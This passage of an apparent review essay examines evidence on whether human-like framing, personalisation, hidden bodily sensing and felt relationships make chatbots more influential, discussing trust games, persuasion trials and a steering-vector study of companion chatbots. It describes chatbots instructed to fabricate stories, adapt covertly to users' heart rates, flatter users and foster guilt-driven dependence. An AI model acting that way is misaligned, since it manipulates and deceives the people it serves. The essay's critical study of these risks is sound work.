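Li and colleagues found that people who considered a triage chatbot more likeable and felt more social presence also trusted it more. Those who trusted it more were more satisfied and more willing to disclose information. Thinking of the chatbot as human-like did not directly predict trust.

These links are weaker evidence than the effects of the cues themselves, because they are correlations between the same people's answers about the same videos. Someone who has a good general impression of a chatbot will probably call it both friendly and trustworthy, even if neither judgement led to the other. The participants were also watching someone else's consultation, so they risked nothing by trusting the chatbot.

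Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested trust with a game in which people decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot, with a real incentive to decide carefully. The average amounts for the most and least human-like versions differed by only 0.002 standard deviations. The study was large enough to rule out a difference of even 0.2 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call small. The trust people reported in the questionnaire did not rise overall either.

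The same cues did affect use, as participants sent about a quarter of a standard deviation more messages to the most human-like version. This may be partly because the chatbot also wrote more, and more text from either side prompted more from the other. An operator that wants longer conversations therefore has a reason to make its chatbot human-like, even if doing so doesn't increase users' trust.

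Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that trust stayed the same because the cues did not make the chatbot seem more competent or intelligent, or make people think it shared their goals. This is plausible, since most people have friends they like but wouldn't trust for financial advice.

The overall result may hide differences between countries. Brazilians reported more trust in the human-like versions, while Japanese participants reported less trust in the version that had a human presentation without the warmth. These comparisons were exploratory, with only about 100 people per version in each country, but they still count against any general claim about how human-like framing affects trust.

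Trust in medical chatbots also depends on circumstances. *Who is more trustworthy?* (Chen, Wang and Qiu, 2026) reports four online experiments in which people looked at screenshots of triage by an AI or a human doctor. Participants trusted the human doctor more. A human-like design made the AI feel psychologically closer, and for minor complaints it felt as close as the human doctor. For sensitive conditions, the human doctor still felt closer.

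Reviews of the wider literature give the premise somewhat more support. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) describes Klein's 2025 meta-analysis of experiments on text-based chatbots, which found that human-like cues had a small positive effect on average. That average combines trust and behaviour with attitudes, feelings and rapport, so it could be positive even if the cues barely increased trust. The size of the effect depended on the type of cue and the task. Ferrario and colleagues add that human-like cues can backfire by seeming uncanny, making angry customers angrier or frustrating experienced users.

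How researchers measure trust is a further reason for caution. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 recent studies and found that 24 measured trust only by asking people about it. Twelve did not define trust. The trust game is one of the few tests in this literature that required people to act on their trust, which is a good reason to give its negative result more weight than questionnaire results.

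### Does it change what people believe or do?

A chatbot could influence people without first gaining their trust, for example by upsetting them. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) examined this possibility with an experiment on charitable giving. They had 360 people talk for three minutes with Alex, a chatbot collecting for an invented wildlife charity. Alex had eight personalities, each combining an optimistic or pessimistic attitude, an authoritative or submissive manner, and emotional or rational appeals. The researchers instructed all eight versions to fabricate realistic data and stories, and the pessimistic ones to dwell on loss and death and never mention hope. Each participant then decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate.

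Donations did not differ significantly between the eight personalities. Of the three traits, only pessimism came close to having an effect. People found the pessimistic versions less trustworthy and less competent and felt worse after talking to them, yet they gave slightly more. This difference was of borderline statistical significance (p = .05) and accounted for about 1% of the variation in donations. The researchers had predicted that optimism would raise more money.

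Genç and colleagues interpret the result as a warning that chatbots can exploit negative emotions to make people comply. Their data only weakly support this, because participants in a better mood gave more across the whole sample, the opposite of what one would expect if feeling bad made people generous.

The experiment is more useful as a warning against treating a correlation between trust and compliance as proof that a design which raises trust will also raise compliance. Participants who trusted Alex more also donated more, by about €0.97 for each point on the trust scale, but the pessimistic versions lowered trust without lowering donations. The correlation may exist because generous people take a kinder view of fundraisers.

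Since every version of Alex had some personality, the experiment could not show whether a human-like chatbot raises more than a plain one. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, came closer to testing that. They asked 955 people to describe either a conspiracy theory they believed or another claim they believed that most experts reject. Participants rated their confidence in the belief from 0 to 100 before and after a two-round conversation in which GPT-4o argued against it. GPT-4o used a neutral tone with half of the participants and imitated the way a person talks with the other half.

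Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other claims, and the human-like tone made no detectable difference. Warmth may even make a chatbot less persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), the most persuasive assistant was neutral and did not refer to people's backgrounds.

Boissin and colleagues conclude that the facts and evidence persuaded participants. This is the most likely explanation, although they reached it by ruling out others, not by varying the quality of the arguments. It also limits how far the result extends, because GPT-4o was arguing against mostly false beliefs and so had a strong case. A human-like manner might matter more when a chatbot has no good arguments, which is when manipulation is most likely.

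### Who the user thinks is speaking

Boissin and colleagues also told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". What people believe about the speaker is easy to confuse with tone, but either can have an effect without the other. Suppose a hospital's chatbot writes to a patient, "That sounds frightening, and I'm glad you told me." The patient may respond to the sympathetic wording while knowing that a program wrote it. If the hospital signs the message "Dr Meyer", the patient also has a false belief about who is speaking.

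*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* separated the effect of who wrote a reply from the effect of who participants were told wrote it. Participants rated replies to patients on an online forum, some written by ChatGPT and some by physicians. They rated ChatGPT's replies as more empathic regardless of who they thought had written them. They also gave higher ratings to replies they attributed to a physician, regardless of who had actually written them. The highest ratings went to ChatGPT's replies when they were attributed to a physician.

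People's preference for messages they think a human wrote is well established. Rubin, Li and colleagues, in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 people, who rated AI-written messages as more empathic and supportive when they believed a human had written them. The messages were identical, so only the belief can explain the difference. Han, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication*, point out that these studies concerned emotional support and may not apply to medical consultations. A message can also seem empathic without influencing anyone's decisions.

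Whether the belief affects persuasion is less clear. In the experiment by Boissin and colleagues, the "expert" was no more persuasive than the AI. Many participants in the "expert" group may not have believed the label. When asked later, only 45% of them clearly described a human, and 21% suspected an AI. But the researchers still found no difference after excluding those who suspected an AI. Boissin told Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, that the result does not mean the source never matters.

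The framing did matter in a similar experiment on COVID-19 conspiracy theories. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, told some participants that their discussion partner was an AI and others that it was a human, such as a journalist or a trainee social worker. Everyone actually debated a chatbot running on the same instructions. Compared with a control group, confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by 8 points among those who thought they were talking to an AI and by 14 points among those who thought they were talking to a human.

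Ballot and colleagues had expected the AI to do better because they thought people would find it less embarrassing to be corrected by a machine. But participants found the supposed AI more threatening and less neutral, and the difference in perceived neutrality statistically accounted for much of its disadvantage. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that they had been talking to a human. If sceptical people are also harder to persuade, excluding them would exaggerate the effect of the human label. The excluded people had started out about as confident in their conspiracy theories as the rest, which makes this bias less likely but does not rule it out.

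The two experiments' results may differ because people care more about health than about, say, the assassination of John F. Kennedy, and so pay more attention to who is advising them. Ballot and colleagues also suggest that the public has become warier of chatbots. In either case, persuasion seems to depend on whether people think the speaker is impartial. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* similarly reports that a chatbot was less persuasive to people whom researchers had led to see it as politically biased.

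### How far the premise holds for adults

Human-like framing makes chatbots seem more human and can keep adults talking for longer, but its effect on their trust is small on average and sometimes negative. There is little evidence that it changes adults' beliefs or decisions when they know they are talking to a program.

A chatbot that passed for human might well gain influence, at least over decisions about health. Peter and colleagues worry that fluent chatbots let users forget they are dealing with machines. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues could not test the effect of passing for human, because they told all participants that they were talking to a language model and instructed the model not to deceive them. Companion apps that tell users "I missed you" are not restricted in this way.

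The experiments also tested only the effect of adding cues to an already fluent chatbot, since even the plainest version in each recent study ran on a language model that could hold a natural conversation. That fluency may do more to win people over than any name or emoji. If so, removing the name and emoji would protect users very little. A conversation of a few minutes about food or wildlife also cannot show how someone would respond to a chatbot after confiding in it for a year.

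## Does knowing the user make a chatbot more persuasive?

The second premise of the argument is that personalisation makes a chatbot's messages more effective. This seems intuitive, since someone who knows a friend well can often tell which argument will move them. A chatbot may also be persuasive for reasons unrelated to the user, so testing the premise requires comparing a personalised chatbot with the same chatbot without personal information. Several well-known results do not come from such a comparison.

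### How persuasive chatbots already are

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the main experiment, people in the United Kingdom rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a persuader and rated it again. A control group chatted about something non-political. Compared with that group, ordinary people recruited online moved opinion by 4.7 points. Elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research beforehand, and they moved opinion by 8.3 points. The AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

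The researchers had told the AI to focus on giving information, which it could do without a profile of the listener. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had returned after eight hours of coaching. Its advantage seems to come mainly from how much it can say in a short time. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

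The AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue. That could matter for children and patients, who often know little about the subject they want advice on, though these conversations were about public policy.

A chatbot's influence can also last. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that between 36% and 42% of the opinion change from a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. It also found that the training methods and instructions that made chatbots more persuasive made their claims less accurate, so a chatbot that persuades people with information may be misinforming them.

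### Kinds of tailoring

"Personalisation" covers several practices. Suppose a 68-year-old retired bus driver asks a chatbot whether to take the cholesterol-lowering tablets his doctor has prescribed.

| What the chatbot uses | How it might use it with him |
|---|---|
| Demographic facts | It gives the risk of heart disease for men of his age |
| Personality | It stresses the tablets' long safety record because he is cautious |
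| Prior opinions | It answers his belief that doctors prescribe too much |
| Familiar examples | It compares a narrowed artery to a blocked fuel line |
| Accumulated memory | It recalls that his brother had a stroke, which he mentioned in March |
| Bodily signals | It adopts a calmer tone because his watch reports a racing pulse |

Some of these change the argument itself. An answer to his own objection gives him a reason he might not otherwise have heard, whereas the fuel line only illustrates a reason he would have heard anyway. The chatbot could use his brother's stroke as evidence about his own risk or as a means of frightening him. We can therefore infer little about the other kinds of tailoring from evidence that one kind works or fails.

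### The evidence for a large effect

In 2024, Matz and colleagues reported some of the most favourable results for personalisation, from four studies with 1,788 people (summarised in Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, 2026). ChatGPT wrote messages on subjects such as exercise, the environment and charitable giving, matched to people's psychological profiles. These messages influenced people significantly more than messages that were not personalised. Some outcomes were ratings of how persuasive a message seemed, which are weaker evidence than a change of mind, but others included how much people were willing to pay or donate.

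A well-known study, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), had 900 people take part in ten-minute written debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side against either another person or GPT-4. Half of the opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

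GPT-4 with personal information raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81.2%. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Imagine that two similar people debate the same question, one against personalised GPT-4 and one against a human, and that one opponent turns out to be more persuasive. If GPT-4 and the human were equally good, the odds that GPT-4 was the winner would be 1 to 1. Raising those odds by 81.2% makes them 1.812 to 1, which converts to a probability as follows:

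probability = 1.812 / (1.812 + 1) = 1.812 / 2.812 ≈ 64.4%

Personalised GPT-4 would win about 64 of every 100 contests, not counting ties. This does not mean that it persuaded 64% of the people it debated.

An 81.2% rise in odds is also much smaller than an 81.2% rise in probability. If a human opponent had a 30% chance of persuading someone, the odds would be 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 1.812 gives odds of about 0.78, or a probability of 44%. Mistaking odds for probability would give 54%. Dalmiere and colleagues make this mistake when they call the figure an increase in the "probability of persuasion", and *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) does too, describing it as an "81.7% higher chance".

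Crediting the whole 81.2% to personalisation is a more serious misreading. The comparison was with human opponents who had no personal information, so the figure combines the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 personal information. The experiment's other results help separate the two effects.

| Opponent | Change in odds, compared with a human without personal information | 95% confidence interval |
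|---|---|---|
| Human with personal information | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without personal information | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with personal information | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

*Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) estimates that giving GPT-4 the profile increased the odds by 48.7% (1.812 divided by 1.219), with a confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6% (P = 0.07). It withdraws the claim that personalised GPT-4 outperformed plain GPT-4, because a calculation error had led the original article to report the difference as statistically significant. The experiment was too small to tell whether the profile more than doubled the odds or had no effect.

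### The evidence for a small effect or none

The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues was large enough to detect a small effect. Nearly 77,000 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers tried three methods of personalisation. They gave the model the person's initial opinion and written reasons for it, they trained models on conversations labelled with the same kind of information plus nine demographic and political facts, and they used a second model to pick the reply it predicted would best persuade that person.

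Personalisation had a real but very small effect, adding an average of 0.43 percentage points to the change in opinion. No method of personalisation added more than one point in any experiment. Telling a model to use facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with only telling it to be persuasive, about five times the average effect of personalisation.

Other results have shrunk once researchers added a proper comparison. Lin and colleagues ran three experiments in which a chatbot tailored political arguments to people's stated preferences, and personalisation appeared to be its most effective strategy. A fourth experiment added a group whose chatbot did not personalise, and found no significant difference, according to the summary in *Personalized to Persuade*. An influential 2024 experiment on conspiracy theories by Costello and colleagues also lacked this comparison. The chatbot personalised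 every conversation meant to change people's beliefs, so the experiment showed that the conversations worked but could not show that personalisation was the reason.

Reviews of the literature cannot yet settle whether personalisation makes a chatbot more persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies and found no overall difference between language models and human persuaders. Only one of the seven, by Salvi and colleagues, used personalisation. The overall result also looks dated beside the 2026 contest with debaters, because seven of the twelve comparisons in the meta-analysis involved a single written message and five involved GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

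Two newer experiments used written messages tailored to individual profiles. In one, Dalmiere and colleagues had 835 people read texts on ten divisive political issues. Even when tailored, GPT-4's texts moved opinions no more than neutral texts did. The study did not include untailored GPT-4 texts, so we cannot tell whether tailoring helped or hurt.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) measured donations instead of opinions. In two experiments with about 650 people each, participants saw six appeals for cancer charities and divided a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Some appeals were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity. In the first experiment, tailored appeals raised no more money than generic ones. In the second, tailored appeals received 13.7% of the bonus on average and generic ones 11.1%. Participants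 in both experiments rated the tailored AI messages no more persuasive than the generic AI messages, so any benefit was small and readers may not have noticed it.

### Familiar examples, and the difference between opinions and decisions

Most of these experiments concerned opinions people already held. Someone asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar illness may have no opinion yet and may have to choose between the chatbot's advice and an expert's. *Personalized to Persuade* reports an experiment designed to resemble that situation.

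The study asked 407 British adults about a flood-barrier project in an invented city. Experts recommended setting aside money for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked with an assistant running on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again.

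The assistant used the same prepared arguments with everyone. For half of the participants, it explained the arguments with terms and analogies from each person's work, studies or hobbies. The researchers varied its tone separately, giving half of the participants greetings, praise and emojis, and the rest neutral replies.

The plain assistant, without warmth or references to the user's background, reduced confidence in the experts the most. Adding either feature alone made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive, while adding both made it about as persuasive as the plain version. The researchers suggest that analogies about someone's job diluted the arguments with words unrelated to the budget, and that personal references may have seemed out of place in an otherwise neutral reply. They did not test either explanation.

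Of the participants who had first approved the budget, between 54% and 60% rejected it after talking with the assistant, depending on the version. Fewer than one in ten moved the other way. The differences between versions were too small to distinguish from chance, so personalisation and tone had changed participants' confidence in the experts without detectably changing their decisions on the budget.

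A person can act on a chatbot's advice without changing their opinion, or the reverse. The bus driver might stop taking his tablets because the chatbot suggested it, while still thinking that his doctor is probably right. He might also become less sure that the tablets are safe and still take them every morning. For him, whether he takes the tablets matters more than a change of a few points on a confidence scale.

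People can also rely more on an assistant that they trust less. Participants who said they knew more about AI considered the assistant less competent but were more likely to reject the budget. The researchers suspect that some of these participants overrated their ability to judge its advice, but this is also untested.

The high rate of switching does not show how often people would abandon a doctor's advice, because the city was imaginary and mistakes had no consequences for participants. All of them also heard the assistant's counterarguments, so the experiment cannot show how many would have changed their minds simply by thinking again. Akbulut and colleagues' DeepMind study of relationship advice cites research closer to ordinary life, in which people reported following a chatbot's advice about their health, careers and relationships after talking with it for 20 minutes. But in a separate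 experiment on moral advice, people seldom adopted suggestions that the AI had justified badly.

### Five days with a chatbot that remembers

The DeepMind study tested accumulated memory by randomly assigning each participant a chatbot that had summaries of earlier conversations, the questionnaire profile, or neither.

Over the five days, participants in all three groups came to feel closer to the chatbot, considered it more competent and useful, and became more willing to take its advice. Those whose chatbot used memory or a questionnaire felt no closer to it than those whose chatbot knew nothing about them. The researchers conclude that repeated exposure mattered more than personalisation. That is a reasonable reading, but every group used a chatbot, so the study cannot show how much these ratings would have changed without one.

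After the first session, both personalised groups were less willing to take the chatbot's advice, by about 0.4 standard deviations. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may resent a chatbot that seems to know them before they have got to know it. This cannot easily explain the result in the memory group, because its chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. But that chatbot already had instructions for personalising its replies, and the researchers acknowledge in a footnote that these may account for the difference. The gap narrowed over the week, especially for people whose chatbot had the questionnaire profile.

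The team also tested whether participants relied too much on the AI. At the end of the week, participants judged an AI's suggestions for unusual uses of a household object, some of which were impossible. They believed that part of their bonus depended on submitting plausible ideas. Personalisation did not lead them to accept more impossible suggestions. People in the memory group did accept slightly more of the plausible ones, but this was one of many exploratory results and could easily be due to chance.

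In another exploratory result, participants revealed more about themselves each day, and the number of disclosures grew fastest with the chatbot that had memory, although people in that group did not describe their conversations as more intimate. If the result holds up, memory could encourage people to supply, without noticing, the information that later personalisation depends on.

The chatbot in the experiment gave advice about relationships and had no product to sell or opinion to promote, so the results don't show how well a chatbot with a memory could push people towards a particular choice.

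### Hidden bodily signals

A watch or headset can give a chatbot information that users never chose to disclose. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people wear a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions the person had chosen to defend. In two of these conversations, the model received the measurements and instructions to infer the person's state and adapt to it without mentioning the measurements.

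Participants did not know about this during the first two conversations. On a seven-point scale, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 on average when it had the signals and 2.33 when it did not. Across all four conversations, their opinions, also measured on a seven-point scale, moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position when it had the signals. Opinions moved at least one point towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and 12 of 46 without them.

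These effects are large, but the experiment was small and changed two things at once. The model that received the signals was also told to work out what the person was feeling and choose a suitable tone. In an earlier check, judges could usually see that a reply had adapted to emotion only when the model had both the instruction and the data. They did not assess whether the model had read the emotion correctly or whether the adaptation persuaded anyone. Giving the model the same instruction with somebody else's heart rate would be a better test of whether the signals themselves matter.

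With the signals, the model also asked fewer questions and made more statements, and the conversations were shorter. This more assertive style alone may have made it seem persuasive.

Halfway through, the researchers told participants about the sensing. Ratings of persuasiveness then fell, and the advantage of having the signals shrank to a statistically insignificant 0.33 points. The effect on opinions did not clearly shrink. Because the disclosure always came at the midpoint, the drop in ratings could also reflect fatigue or familiarity. One participant who knew about the sensing said, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it." If others are like this participant, telling people that a chatbot uses their pulse may make them warier without helping them recognise the influence.

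### Why the results differ

Much of the conflict disappears when equivalent comparisons are used. The corrected result from Salvi and colleagues is imprecise enough to be compatible with a benefit as small as the one in the 77,000-person study.

The answer also depends on how researchers measure persuasion. Eder and colleagues had 1,000 people discuss a topic with a chatbot that took one side and had either an extroverted or an introverted manner. People considered the chatbot more trustworthy, competent and persuasive when it shared their opinion. Matching their personality had little or no effect, and introverts trusted the introverted chatbot less. But people who already agree with a chatbot have little reason to change their minds, so when they call it persuasive, they are mostly expressing approval. Knowing a user's opinions may be more useful for winning their trust, by agreeing with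 them, than for changing their mind.

Tailoring can make a chatbot more persuasive only if different people need different arguments. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI was more persuasive than humans in nearly every demographic, political and psychological group they examined. If presenting many facts works on almost everyone, information about the user's age or politics should add little. The psychologists Teeny and Matz add that tailoring to a trait should not help if the person does not care about that trait. They expect deeper characteristics, such as moral values, to be more useful than age or gender.

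Personalising the substance of an argument seems more likely to make it persuasive than personalising its style. *Personalized to Persuade* mentions an experiment in which people agreed more with an AI's advice in two of three tasks when its explanations matched their own criteria for the decision. In another, people relied less on a chatbot that imitated the way their own social group speaks. Personalisation could therefore be more powerful in medicine than in politics, because a patient's kidney disease can be a decisive reason to avoid a drug, while a voter's age is seldom a decisive reason to support a tax. A chatbot that mentions the kidney disease is engaging the patient's reasoning, so its extra influence would not be objectionable.

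A chatbot's information about a user can also be wrong. In the first experiment by Caffier and colleagues, appeals tailored to the wrong kind of reader raised less money than those tailored to the right kind. In both experiments, people found AI-written appeals less persuasive when the tailoring was wrong than when there was none. A chatbot's memory can distort what a user said, so mistakes may offset some of the persuasive benefit of accurate personalisation.

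For adults discussing public issues, knowing a few facts about the person adds little to a well-informed chatbot's persuasiveness. Knowing the user is more likely to matter where personal facts bear directly on the decision, or where a chatbot can react to someone's state from moment to moment, but the evidence for this is limited.

### What months of disclosure might add

None of the trials described here gave people more than five days of conversation with a chatbot, and none selected people who depended on one. The personal information they used was mostly a short profile, a stated opinion or a summary of recent conversations. A companion chatbot may have a year of someone's messages, which can show fears they have told nobody else and which arguments have persuaded them before.

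A record of a user's past conversations would plausibly give a chatbot more influence. It could reveal which worry lies behind a refusal, when the person is too tired to argue, or whose approval they want. On the hidden-influence account, these are the weaknesses that manipulation exploits, and a questionnaire about age and politics reveals little about them. But someone who has talked to a chatbot for a year has also had time to learn its habits and catch its mistakes, and may notice when it brings up something private to win a point.

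The small effect in political experiments does not show which of these possibilities is correct. It would be just as unjustified to assume that influence grows steadily with the amount of stored information. Ten thousand messages may contain only a few facts relevant to any one decision, and a chatbot would have to find them and use them well.

A direct test would be difficult but possible. Researchers could recruit adults who already use a companion chatbot, obtain their consent, and temporarily withhold the chatbot's memory from a random half. The chatbot could then recommend something harmless, such as one of two equally good books, and the researchers could compare how many people in each half chose it. Both halves would have similar histories with the chatbot, so a difference would show the effect of the stored knowledge. The test would still be imperfect, because some users would notice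 that their companion had forgotten them, feel hurt, and might reject its recommendation for that reason alone.

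## Does a felt relationship give a chatbot power over its user?

Someone who felt hurt because a companion chatbot had forgotten them would be reacting as people do to a friend. The third premise of the argument is that this sense of a relationship adds pressure to do as the chatbot suggests. Suppose Marta, who lives alone, has talked to a companion chatbot every evening for a year. If it suggests cancelling a visit to her sister, she may agree because she finds the reasons good. According to the premise, she would also feel some pressure to agree because the suggestion came from that chatbot.

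### Bonds, dependence and trust

Marta's relationship with Leo is one-sided, or parasocial. Horton and Wohl introduced the idea to describe the strong feelings that radio and television audiences have for performers who do not know them. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that chatbots, unlike these performers, answer the user. Leo's replies may seem to return Marta's affection, but the relationship is still one-sided if the program feels nothing.

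*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) lists four signs of attachment: people want to stay close to the other party, suffer when separated, turn to the other for comfort, and draw enough security from the bond to get on with their lives. Dependence is closer to addiction, and Hwang and colleagues measure it by asking whether the chatbot dominates someone's thoughts, whether they feel an urge to use it more and more, and whether they would become restless without it.

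Trust is a willingness to rely on someone who could let you down. People can trust without attachment, as they do with a pharmacist they would never miss. Marta could adore Leo and still ignore its advice about her pension. She could also depend on Leo long after the conversations had stopped giving her much pleasure. The law of undue influence looks for trust and confidence, which attachment alone does not establish.

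Some users are attached to their chatbots. De Freitas describes a survey in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a close family member, while ChatGPT users ranked their assistant below every human relationship. Replika users also expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology, though less than a pet. The Replika respondents had kept using the app, so these surveys show how strong a bond can become but not how common such bonds are. Users do not always set out to form a bond. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), 53% of those who mainly used a chatbot for entertainment described it in terms such as "friend" or "emotional support". Reddit users quoted in *Technically Love* (2026) also write about being attached or addicted to AI partners.

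### How a bond could become influence

People grow closer by telling each other personal things, and they tell more to those they are close to. A chatbot can start this cycle by sharing made-up personal details. *Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, 2026) cites a three-week experiment in which participants disclosed more deeply after a chatbot disclosed things about itself. If a chatbot claims to be afraid of being forgotten, its user may reply with a real fear, which the operator can then store. The cycle does not always start, however. In a 2021 study of an older chatbot, Mitsuku, people disclosed less to it and liked it less over three weeks.

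Guilt could make it hard to leave a chatbot even for someone who gets little comfort from it. De Freitas argues that close relationships involve two separate motives, seeking care when distressed and giving care when someone else is distressed. A chatbot that says it is lonely appeals to the caregiving motive, which De Freitas calls "caregiving-system capture". If Marta also relies on Leo for comfort, leaving would mean losing that comfort and abandoning someone who seems to need her.

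A user's fear of losing the companion gives power mainly to the operator, which can raise the price, change the character or close the service. Marta might accept terms from Leo's operator that she would refuse from a company whose product she could easily replace.

People who turn to a chatbot for comfort might also come to trust its advice. After Leo has consoled Marta through a bereavement, she may give more weight to its opinion about her sister or her money. Short experiments have found little sign that warmth makes people trust a chatbot more, but they could not test the effect of a year of consolation.

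### Four weeks with a chatbot that seeks a relationship

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two trials of 3,534 British adults in total. In one, 2,028 people signed up to talk with a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later. The researchers wanted to vary how strongly the chatbot's replies invited a relationship while changing as little else as possible.

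They did this by altering the model's internal calculations. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which passes long lists of numbers, known as activations, to the next. A steering vector is another list of numbers that software adds to the activations at one layer:

adjusted activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The number λ sets the strength of the vector. At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual. Positive values produce more humour, professed emotion, claims of lived experience and interest in the user, while negative values produce cold, formal replies. To find the vector, the researchers assembled about 16,000 pairs of replies, each with one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding reply. They adjusted the vector until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made the relationship-avoiding ones more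 likely.

Instructing the model to be warm would have been simpler than steering it, but users can easily undo such an instruction. In simulated conversations, requests such as "act more like a tool" shifted models instructed to be warm by about four points on a ten-point scale but barely affected strongly steered ones.

In the main trial, each person talked for five to ten minutes a day with Meta's Llama 3.1, set to one of five doses (λ) from −1 to +1. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. The table compares the friendly versions (λ above 0) with the cold ones (λ below 0) on scales from 0 to 100.

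| Participants' rating | Friendly minus cold, averaged over the month | Change during the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | Advantage of the friendly versions shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (no clear difference) | No clear change in the difference |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with friendly versions |
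| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with friendly versions |

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to repeat it. A gambler may want to play more while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues used the engagement and likeability ratings to measure liking, and the sadness ratings to measure wanting. With the friendly chatbots, liking fell while wanting grew. Liking for the cold chatbots rose, which accounts for about half of the narrowing of the gap in liking between the two types.

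However, sadness at the end of a conversation is a weak measure of wanting, because a person can be sorry that something is ending without craving it. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access.

Over time, about 23% of participants liked their chatbot less but became sadder when conversations ended. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who used a friendly chatbot instead of a cold one, one more developed this pattern. The estimate was one more for every 11 when people discussed personal matters with a friendly chatbot instead of politics with a cold one. These figures count anyone whose liking fell and sadness rose, however slightly, so the pattern may be an early sign of dependence but is not a diagnosis.

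A behavioural test gave a less clear result. At the end, the researchers told participants they would shut down the servers, and let them leave or spend unpaid time saying goodbye. In the four-week trial, 44% said goodbye, and the odds were about twice as high as after a single session. Friendly and cold versions did not differ overall.

Engagement, attachment and interest in future AI companionship all peaked at a friendliness dose of λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1, possibly because extreme displays of emotion put people off. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The typical 2025 model matched a dose of about 0.3, already close to the dose that produced the most attachment, and scores were rising by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale.

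The friendlier versions brought no detectable benefit to psychosocial health, measured with standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact. People did feel slightly better immediately after talking to a friendly chatbot, but this effect shrank over the weeks. This fits an earlier finding, described by De Freitas, that companions relieve loneliness temporarily but the benefit does not build up over a week. Both groups in the comparison used a chatbot, so the results cannot show whether using one at all helped or harmed them. People who had talked about personal matters for a month ended with about the same emotional health as the single-session group, but the researchers had not assigned people to the two trials at random.

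Reliance is the most relevant measure for the third premise. It combined one question about wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions and another about having used its information or acted on its advice. Friendly versions raised the score by 2.7 points out of 100. This is some evidence that a bond affects what people do, but the effect is small, the data are self-reported, and part of the increase may reflect only a wish to talk.

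Even a small increase in reliance could matter because the steering also changed the quality of the advice. In separate tests, the model's sycophancy score rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = +1.5. People may therefore have become slightly more willing to act on the model's advice as it became much more likely to agree with them. Some of their attachment may also have been a response to flattery rather than warmth.

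Memory had little effect on most of these outcomes, although participants readily noticed it. Participants also found friendly versions without memory more personalised than cold ones, so people may mistake a chatbot's warmth for knowledge of them.

### Messages that make it hard to leave

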